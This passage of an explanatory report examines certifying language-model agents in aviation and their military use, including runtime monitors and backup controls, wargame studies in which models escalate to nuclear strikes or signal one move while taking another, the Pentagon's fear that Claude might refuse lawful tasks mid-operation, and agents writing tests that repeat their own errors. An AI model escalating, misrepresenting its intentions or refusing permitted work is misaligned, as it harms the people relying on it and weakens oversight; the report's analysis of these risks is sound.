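| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No set share of the code |
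| E | None | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a conventional program must accept a diversion airport only if the runway is long enough, the crosswind is within limits and the aircraft will arrive with enough fuel. Engineers write this as a requirement, break it into more detailed ones and link each of these to code and tests. Anyone can then trace a line of code back to the reason for it, or a requirement to the test that checks it. At Level A, the tests must also show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own. That takes four tests, one in which the airport meets all three conditions and three in which it fails only one, a different one each time.

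The engineers must also show that the program finishes in time and handles bad input. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions they examine.

Nobody has shown statistically that software built by this process meets the billion-hour limit. Even if 10,000 aircraft flew for 30 years without a catastrophic software failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 300 million hours, more than three times the limit. The argument for DO-178C is that engineers understand the program, have a reason for every part and have tested each one, and that software built this way has a good record.

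### Where a language-model agent stops fitting

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace this program with an agent that reads weather reports and airline messages, chooses an airport and enters the route.

The engineers first have to decide how much harm a fault could do. For a program with one function, they can list the ways it might fail. An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned, so they have to assume the worst outcome its authorized scope allows. An agent that can change the flight path without the pilot's approval may well need Level A, but a lower level may be enough for one that can only display a suggestion.

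They then need requirements precise enough to test. The rule about runway, wind and fuel is precise, but a conventional program can already apply it. The manufacturer would want a language model for everything else, such as understanding a garbled message about a partly closed runway, and nobody can list every such message with the correct response. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) similarly concludes that certification based on requirements is unsuitable for AI systems because developers build them from data.

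Tracing the code to requirements is no easier. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and engineers could justify every line of it. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as checking the runway. DO-178C also expects engineers to remove or justify anything that serves no requirement. A general model can write sonnets, for example, and engineers have no way to remove that ability and show that the rest still works.

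Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. A language model runs nearly the same instructions for every question, so one test could run almost all of the code without showing much about how the model will answer the next question.

Making the agent repeatable is easier. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but engineers can turn off this randomness, freeze the weights and limit the number of steps. The agent should then give the same answer to the same input. It may still be unpredictable, because it could choose the right airport after one message and the wrong one after a slightly reworded version.

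The manufacturer would also struggle to update the agent. When engineers change a conventional program, they work out which parts the change affects and retest those. A new version of a language model may have different weights throughout, so the engineers would have little basis for relying on any earlier test results.

Even if the agent had a lower average error rate than pilots, that would not be enough to show it was safer. Two pilots can disagree with each other, and pilots in different aircraft make different mistakes. If 10,000 aircraft carry the same model, one flaw can affect all of them on the same afternoon. It is still reasonable to measure both error rates, because pilots are unpredictable too and nobody traces their decisions to requirements. If the agent chose badly less often than pilots do, a supporter could argue that keeping it out of the cockpit would lead to more deaths.

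### A smaller job and a simple backup

Developers have a better chance of getting a learned system certified if they give it one narrow job. In *CoDANN II*, EASA studied a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images, working with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such networks. The developers can specify the distances, lighting and weather in which the network must work, collect images that represent those conditions, and test it on images not used in training.

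EASA calls this kind of evidence learning assurance. It starts with the operational design domain, an exact description of the conditions in which the learned part must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies learning assurance to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress data. This case is easier than most because engineers can compare the networks' advice with the original data.

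Researchers can also prove some properties of small networks mathematically. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues analysed 45 experimental collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. They proved that some properties held across whole ranges of inputs, such as every intruder distance between two limits, and found inputs that violated others. A language model has billions of weights and accepts any text, so nobody can produce such proofs for its behaviour as a whole.

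The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have taken the same narrow approach in their joint work on ARP6983/ED-324, a development standard for machine learning in aviation. The drafts concentrate on models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, so they suit the traffic detector but are a poor fit for the diversion agent.

Another approach is to assume the learned system will sometimes fail and to add a runtime monitor. This simple conventional program checks each command and switches to an equally simple backup if the command is dangerous. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers can build the monitor and the backup to DO-178C and don't need the same evidence for the learned system.

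The arithmetic is much kinder than for testing alone. If the learned system gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those commands, the combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

To support the first figure, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 flight hours without a dangerous command. Ten aircraft could fly that many hours in a year. To support the second, it needs about 300,000 simulated dangerous commands without a miss.

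The calculation holds only if the simulated commands resemble those the learned system would really give, and if the backup works in the same circumstances. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the backup navigation computer failed, and then the main one failed for the same reason. Both ran the same software, and the rocket's sideways speed produced a number too large for it to convert.

A monitor also needs a simple definition of danger. For the diversion agent, it could reject any airport where the runway is too short, the crosswind is too strong or the aircraft would arrive with too little fuel. It couldn't check whether the agent had understood a message that the airport's fire service was closed. The monitor can prevent the failures that engineers could write requirements for, and the pilot would still have to catch the others.

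### The FAA's more gradual approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, mainly distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. EASA's levels depend on what people do, but under the FAA's distinction a traffic detector with frozen weights is learned AI even if it acts alone. This matters because tests of a fixed system can remain valid, while a system that keeps changing may no longer match the version that passed.

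In its roadmap, the FAA plans to start with uses where a failure would do little harm and to build on existing rules and industry standards. It also warns against treating AI as a person, and assigns responsibility to the people who design and operate it. The roadmap is a plan, so it doesn't set requirements for manufacturers comparable to those in NPA 2025-07.

The FAA and EASA are cooperating. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped EASA develop its proposal. Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two regulators announced regular leadership reviews to track routes to certification and automation in the cockpit. Common requirements would help manufacturers, who usually need approval on both sides of the Atlantic, but the reviews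 are only a first step towards them.

### Where agents are already useful

An aerospace company can use agents in its offices and factories without putting one on an aircraft. Agents could compare bracket designs, follow up on late deliveries, sort maintenance records or write software. McKinsey's 2026 figures for advanced manufacturing suggest that some companies already use agents in supply chains and software engineering.

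Certification involves a lot of paperwork that agents might do. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) proposes using AI to handle the many regulations and standards that apply to a new kind of engine. Xcert AI, one of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference, helps engineers work through compliance requirements, according to AVweb.

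Some of the AI tools that aerospace companies use are assistants rather than agents. For example, the engine maker GE Aerospace introduced AI Wingmate for its employees in 2024, mainly to answer questions and summarise documents.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has documented a clearer case of an agent in use. In December 2025, its engineers used Anthropic's Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. According to NASA, the model studied images and terrain data and set the waypoints for drives of 210 and 246 metres. Anthropic says Claude also wrote the commands and criticised and revised its own route. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers tested them on a simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

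The engineers made only minor changes. According to Anthropic, one was at a narrow passage, where images taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The reviewers had better information than the agent, so they could do more than judge whether its plan looked reasonable. But these were expert engineers with plenty of reason to be careful, and their demonstration is weak evidence of how well a busy maintenance office would check its thousandth record.

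### Errors that pass the final inspection

Under a sensible rule in EASA's conference paper, such a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. An agent could therefore write flight software without meeting DO-178C itself, as long as the software goes through all the usual checks.

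Whether those checks catch the agent's mistakes depends on the mistake.

| An agent's mistake | Check on the finished product | Would it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a wing part too thin | A test at 150% of the highest expected load | Usually |
| Writes code that doesn't meet the requirement | Tests based on the requirement | Usually, if someone else wrote them |
| Orders the wrong alloy in the right shape | Measuring the part | No, someone has to test the metal |
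| Writes the wrong requirement | Tests based on that requirement | No, the software passes |
| Copies the age of an engine part incorrectly | Looking at the part | Probably not |

People have made several of these mistakes without using agents. In 2024, the *New York Times* reported that titanium with false certificates had gone into parts for Boeing and Airbus jets. The problem was discovered after a supplier noticed small corrosion holes in the metal, long after it had entered the supply chain.

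The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a mistake in the requirements. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. The software essentially did what its designers had specified. They had let it act on a single sensor and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Testing the code against those requirements could not have revealed that the requirements were wrong.

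Maintenance records are especially vulnerable because they are sometimes the only evidence that a part is due for replacement. Airlines must replace certain engine discs after a fixed number of flights, for example 15,000. If an agent copies 12,400 flights as 10,400, the airline will keep the disc for 2,000 flights too many, which is 500 days at four flights a day, and the disc may look normal throughout. Conventional software could catch the mistake by recounting the flights from the aircraft's log, unless the agent also compiled that log.

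The same problem arises when an agent writes both the software and its tests. Suppose it misreads ten of 1,000 requirements. If engineers write the tests and catch nine of the ten mistakes, one remains. If the agent writes the tests and repeats its misreading in six of the ten cases, at least six mistakes remain, each with a passing test. A second agent that runs on the same model may repeat many of these misreadings. For many Level A checks, DO-178C already requires that someone other than the author verify the work. A manufacturer that uses agents should apply this rule to models as well as people, and should have engineers write tests directly from the requirements for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

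## Defence: agents in military staff work, planning and weapons

A defence ministry, unlike an aircraft maker, largely writes its own rules and tests its own systems, so its leaders can order faster adoption. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, did this on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

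Aerospace and defence companies had seemed much less eager in Capgemini's survey of October 2024, where they tied for last place in interest in agents. This doesn't contradict the strategy, because Capgemini surveyed company executives, not the armed forces, and did so 15 months earlier. A company that makes engine parts may have little use for agents and still supply an air force that wants to use them widely. The strategy is also an order from Hegseth, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than of what military units were using.

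### Seven projects and their deadlines

Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader. Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Enterprise Agents covers office work, and GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. The other four cover new ways of fighting with AI, simulation, turning intelligence into weapons faster, and deterrence.

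| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | Each service, command and agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up |
| 9 April | The department sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models |
| 8 July | Contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" wording |
| 9 July | The seven projects give their first demonstrations with military users |
| Every month | Project leaders show their progress to senior officials |
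| Within 30 days of a model's public release | Staff can use the new model |

He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In June, President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI further (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing. If a command ran 100 independent trials a day for all 30 days and saw no failures, it could use the rule of three to claim a failure rate of at most about 0.1% from those 3,000 trials. When the next model arrived a few months later, the command would have to start testing again.

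Some of the department's rules are stricter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help investigators after an accident.

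### Office work, planning and weapons

News about "military AI" can refer to very different systems.

| Use | What the system does | Who takes the final action | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafts reports, searches policies, processes forms | A member of staff, or sometimes an agent | Delay a contract or corrupt a record |
| Planning and targeting support | Proposes plans or targets | A commander | Send ships to the wrong port or bombs to the wrong building |
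| Autonomous weapons | Select and attack targets | The weapon, after a person activates it | Kill someone before anyone can intervene |

An autonomous weapon isn't necessarily an AI agent. For example, a ship's gun that fires at any fast incoming object selects its own targets but doesn't plan. A drone isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon either, because a person may make all the targeting decisions for a remotely operated drone (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

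This makes it hard to judge from equipment figures how far autonomy has spread. According to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), the department sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 unmanned vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems to its Middle East command in 2026. The figures don't show how many of these can select their own targets. The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the latest preparations.

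### GenAI.mil

The department has made the most visible progress in office work. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work, including sensitive material. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that 1.5 million personnel were using it, up from 80,000 AI users in December. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million users by the end of August, more than half the workforce.

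Most users of the Pentagon's AI platform probably use it lightly. The June figure is very unlikely to be a count of daily users, although The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes it that way. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), reported that same month that 1.6 million people had used the platform at some point and had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in six months. Even 99 million prompts would be only about 62 per person, or one every three days.

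Staff had also built 100,000 agents as of April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and hundreds of thousands by late June, according to CDAO. These totals would include agents that were built quickly and never used again. They also don't separate out the agents that can change something outside the conversation, so some of those counted may be assistants.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the service on 9 February, but department staff did not get access to ChatGPT or xAI's Grok until the end of August, nearly seven months later. Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model, but the delay makes the department's 30-day target look ambitious.

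The platform reminds users to double-check its output, according to Joint Base San Antonio. A clerk can often correct a mistake in office work, but by then a planning system may have already used the wrong figure.

### Thunderforge and a harbour chart

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US Department of Defense, announced a planning system called Thunderforge in March 2025. The data company Scale AI leads the project. Microsoft provides language models, and the arms maker Anduril provides software that connects military systems. The unit chose the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. Thunderforge is meant to help them plan campaigns, divide resources across a region and assess strategy.

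The unit has described Thunderforge's components in more detail than its workflow. From those components, a plan to evacuate 2,000 civilians from an island might develop roughly like this:

1. A planner enters the mission, the deadline and the limits, such as how many ships are free.
2. Agents collect data on ships, ports, fuel, weather and hostile forces.
3. A language model drafts several plans.
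4. Simulation software plays out each plan and estimates how long it would take and what could go wrong.
5. The agents compare the results and revise the plans.
6. Staff officers check the plans, the commander chooses one, and the staff issue the orders.

Suppose the harbour was 11 metres deep when last surveyed, but silt has since reduced that to nine, and the best ship for the evacuation needs ten. If the agents and the simulator both use the old chart, every plan that includes this ship will succeed in simulation. Asking for 20 plans instead of three wouldn't help, because they would all contain the same error. An officer could discover the error by telephoning the harbour master, but not by spending the same ten minutes comparing plans on the screen.

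Simulation is still useful for finding plans that would leave forces without fuel or need one ship in two places at once, but it can't establish how often the whole system fails in reality. Exercises could supply some evidence, although 50 independent exercises without a serious mistake would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

### Language models in wargames

A feasible plan can still be a bad idea. In a crisis, for example, a planning system might favour attacks over talks. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested for this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had eight agents, all running on the same model, play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, each agent chose from 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences.

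All five models the researchers tested tended to escalate. The researchers scored de-escalation at −2 points, a show of force at 4 and a nuclear attack at 60. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. These scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, and all five models are now obsolete.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended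 games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The 95% figure represents 20 of 21 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. That range applies only to games like Payne's. A military planner would normally ask a model for options instead of telling it to act as president. The models may also generate dramatic moves, as they would for fiction, or base their moves on the premise that nobody dies in a game.

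People also escalate in wargames, so it matters how language models compare with them. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with details of the scenario.

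Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested something closer to a request for advice in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios and compared their recommendations. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The choice of supplier can therefore influence the advice, and a command that switches models every few months may get different advice without intending to.

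Instructions also affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical changes and found substantially less escalation. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result weakens any claim that language models are inherently prone to escalation. But if small changes can reduce escalation, others can presumably increase it, so the department would need to test each system with the instructions and data its planners use.

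It could do this by giving the system several hundred problems from past exercises, each worded in several ways, and asking experienced officers to rate the advice without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. This would be much more informative than another simulated game between fictional presidents.

### How long an officer has to check a target

Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool that would greatly speed up targeting. Speed could make human approval better or worse. Suppose a commander must decide within 30 minutes and the staff need 25 to find suitable targets, leaving five to check them. If a tool finds the targets in ten seconds, the staff could spend nearly all of the half hour checking.

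They could also use the time to attack more targets. An officer who reviews 12 proposed targets in a 12-hour shift has an hour for each, but would have only two minutes for each if there were 360. If 2% of the 360 were wrong, the officer would have about seven mistakes to catch per shift, and would probably miss several at that pace.

Reporting from Gaza suggests that human review of AI-generated targets can become cursory. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* cited Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a militant, although they knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Lavender was a predictive tool rather than an agent, but a person approving an agent's proposals would face the same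 pressure to decide quickly.

In air defence, even a careful officer may not have enough time to decide well. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The operators had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

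### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily require a human to approve each attack. For example, a commander might release a drone to attack air-defence radars within a ten-kilometre square over the next 30 minutes. The commander uses judgement in choosing the weapon, the area and the time, but doesn't know which radar the drone will hit or whether an ambulance will be parked beside it.

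In the US, most new autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before use. The reviewers include the defence department's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must keep to the commander's limits on time and area, and if it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. If a system changes by learning, it needs testing again.

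Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base from sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber operations altogether, so it wouldn't cover an agent that broke into an enemy's power network.

The directive's largest gap for AI agents is in planning. If an agent proposes 50 targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, the officer has formally selected the targets. The missiles fired at them then count as semi-autonomous at most, which means they generally don't need senior review. The directive's strictest checks therefore don't cover software that may have effectively chosen all 50 targets, although they do cover a drone that picks a single radar.

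The 2023 version still seems to be in force, since *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was calling for an update to its definitions in July 2026. But in his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI policy with his new priorities. The senior reviews are department policy rather than law, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive them. Congress requires the department to report changes to the directive, which would make it harder to weaken the rules unnoticed.

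### The dispute with Anthropic

Because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, a contract for "any lawful use" of an AI model covers its use in such weapons. Anthropic refused to accept this for Claude. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on access for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

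Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, describes much broader restrictions. He told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). If he is right about the company's final terms, the department was giving up far more than two unusual uses, but the petition contradicts him.

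Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the best current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department worried about reliability too, fearing that Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. It also objected in principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

When talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. On 4 March, the department formally applied the label under two laws. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* explains that contractors had to certify that they didn't use Anthropic's models in their military work. Yet according to CNBC, the armed forces kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed.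 That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too risky to rely on, although the armed forces may not have been able to replace it quickly.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results were opposite. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

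On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

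Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other federal agencies may use it.

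None of these judges had to decide whether a language model is safe enough to control a weapon. A supplier's refusal is also a weak way to settle it, because the department can turn to a competitor with fewer conditions, and the supplier may agree next year. But "any lawful use" removes one of the few limits that anyone outside the department could set, so the department's own testing matters more.

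### When waiting is dangerous

Hegseth's argument about delay is strongest for weapons that defend people from attacks already under way. Suppose five drones a month attack a base, and a new system would stop four of them. Delaying the system three months for a review would let through 12 drones it could have stopped. The review is justified only if it is likely to prevent something worse, such as the system shooting down a friendly helicopter.

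The department applied this reasoning in a memorandum on counter-drone systems in autumn 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the announcement. Under the memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and should generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. They don't have to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

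The department also requires officials who deny a request to send written reasons to a special task force. The announcement mentions no such requirement for approvals, so officials have a reason to approve, much as insurance reviewers do.

The case for haste is weaker for a general planning agent. Staff can already plan without it, so a three-month delay would only prolong slower planning, which may or may not lead to deaths. A mistake by the agent could do far more harm than a missed drone if it led a commander to misread a crisis. An opponent that plans faster could gain an advantage, but only if its plans are any good. Hegseth made the same judgement about delay for every AI project, although the harm from waiting and from failure differs greatly between a drone defence and a system that advises on war.

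### Who can check

Outsiders can test little of this. Utah published how often doctors agreed with its prescription system, but Hegseth's project leaders report to senior officials inside the department, and part of his strategy is in a classified annex. Even after an attack, public information often doesn't show how much control a person had.

Some secrecy is justified. If the department revealed that a drone mistakes certain buses for missile launchers, an enemy could use those buses as decoys or hide launchers among them. But the department could show cleared evaluators the full test results and publish simpler facts, such as how many systems had passed senior review, how many had received waivers and whether people outside the project had run the tests.

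The department weakened one such check in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered its independent testing office to cut its staff by about half, to 46. Congress can demand classified briefings. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a military research centre, notes that both committee versions of the 2026 defence bill provided for teams to oversee and assess AI models. These teams would work for the department, so its leaders would decide how independent they were.

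### Two more years in Geneva

International law already limits how armed forces can use autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States haven't agreed on a treaty with specific rules for these weapons, though they have discussed one for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

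The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that Russia obstructed tighter restrictions by dragging out the talks. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a proposal.

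The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict all others.

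Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty without the countries that object, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But a treaty without the US, Russia and Israel wouldn't bind some of the countries most likely to build and use these weapons.

For now, most of the detailed rules are national, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Its more detailed 2024 policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires senior officers to take responsibility for the safe and ethical use of AI in their parts of the organisation.

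Like Directive 3000.09, the British policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though it sounds stricter. The ministry gives the example of a warship that must be able to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than any person could react. People control such a system by setting its limits beforehand. That works for a gun that fires only at objects approaching the ship at several times the speed of sound, because engineers can define the target in advance and test the gun against it. They would find it much harder to write limits for a language model that has to decide whether a parked lorry belongs to an army or a farmer.

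## Law, liability and incident reporting across the sectors

A company's legal duties depend heavily on what it uses an agent for. The EU's AI Act would apply to a shop's system for answering customers but not to an army's system for sorting possible targets, even if both used the same language model. The rules differ again for aircraft, for medical devices and for health insurance quotes.

### The EU AI Act by sector

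The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and design for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use as sensitive, as it does for hiring and credit assessment. So can a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs approval from an outside body.

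These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Use | Position under the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
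| Assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | High-risk, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Handling insurance claims | Generally not high-risk | No high-risk date |
| Medical devices that need outside approval | High-risk, as regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Ordinary retail | Generally not high-risk, but customers must know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
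| Aviation products | Covered through aviation law | Depends on EASA's rules |
| Systems used only for military purposes | Exempt | Never |

Oddly, a system that sets the price of a health insurance policy is classed as high-risk, but an agent that refuses a claim under the same policy generally isn't, even though a refusal can leave the customer without treatment.

In healthcare, whether EU law treats software as high-risk often depends on whether it is a medical device. If a company offered Doctronic's prescription system in the EU, it would probably need outside approval as a device, which would make it high-risk. An agent that books routine appointments wouldn't normally be high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be.

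A retailer has few duties for an agent that sells goods such as kettles, but an agent that screens job applicants or decides who may pay in instalments can be high-risk. The retailer's chatbot must also make clear to customers that it is AI. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. Because the duty protects people, it probably doesn't require a customer's shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's software. Whether an agent must do so was the main issue between Amazon and Perplexity.

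The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA's proposal is a step towards that. The military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a defence ministry passed its surveillance system to the police, the Act would apply to the police's use of it.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and delay the Act's excessive demands without fixing them. The delay is easier to defend for medical devices, which already need approval under other law, than for insurance pricing, where the Act would add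 more to existing rules.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

Companies that develop the largest general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents. A 2026 incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system (unrelated to the American programme of the same name), showed why such duties matter.

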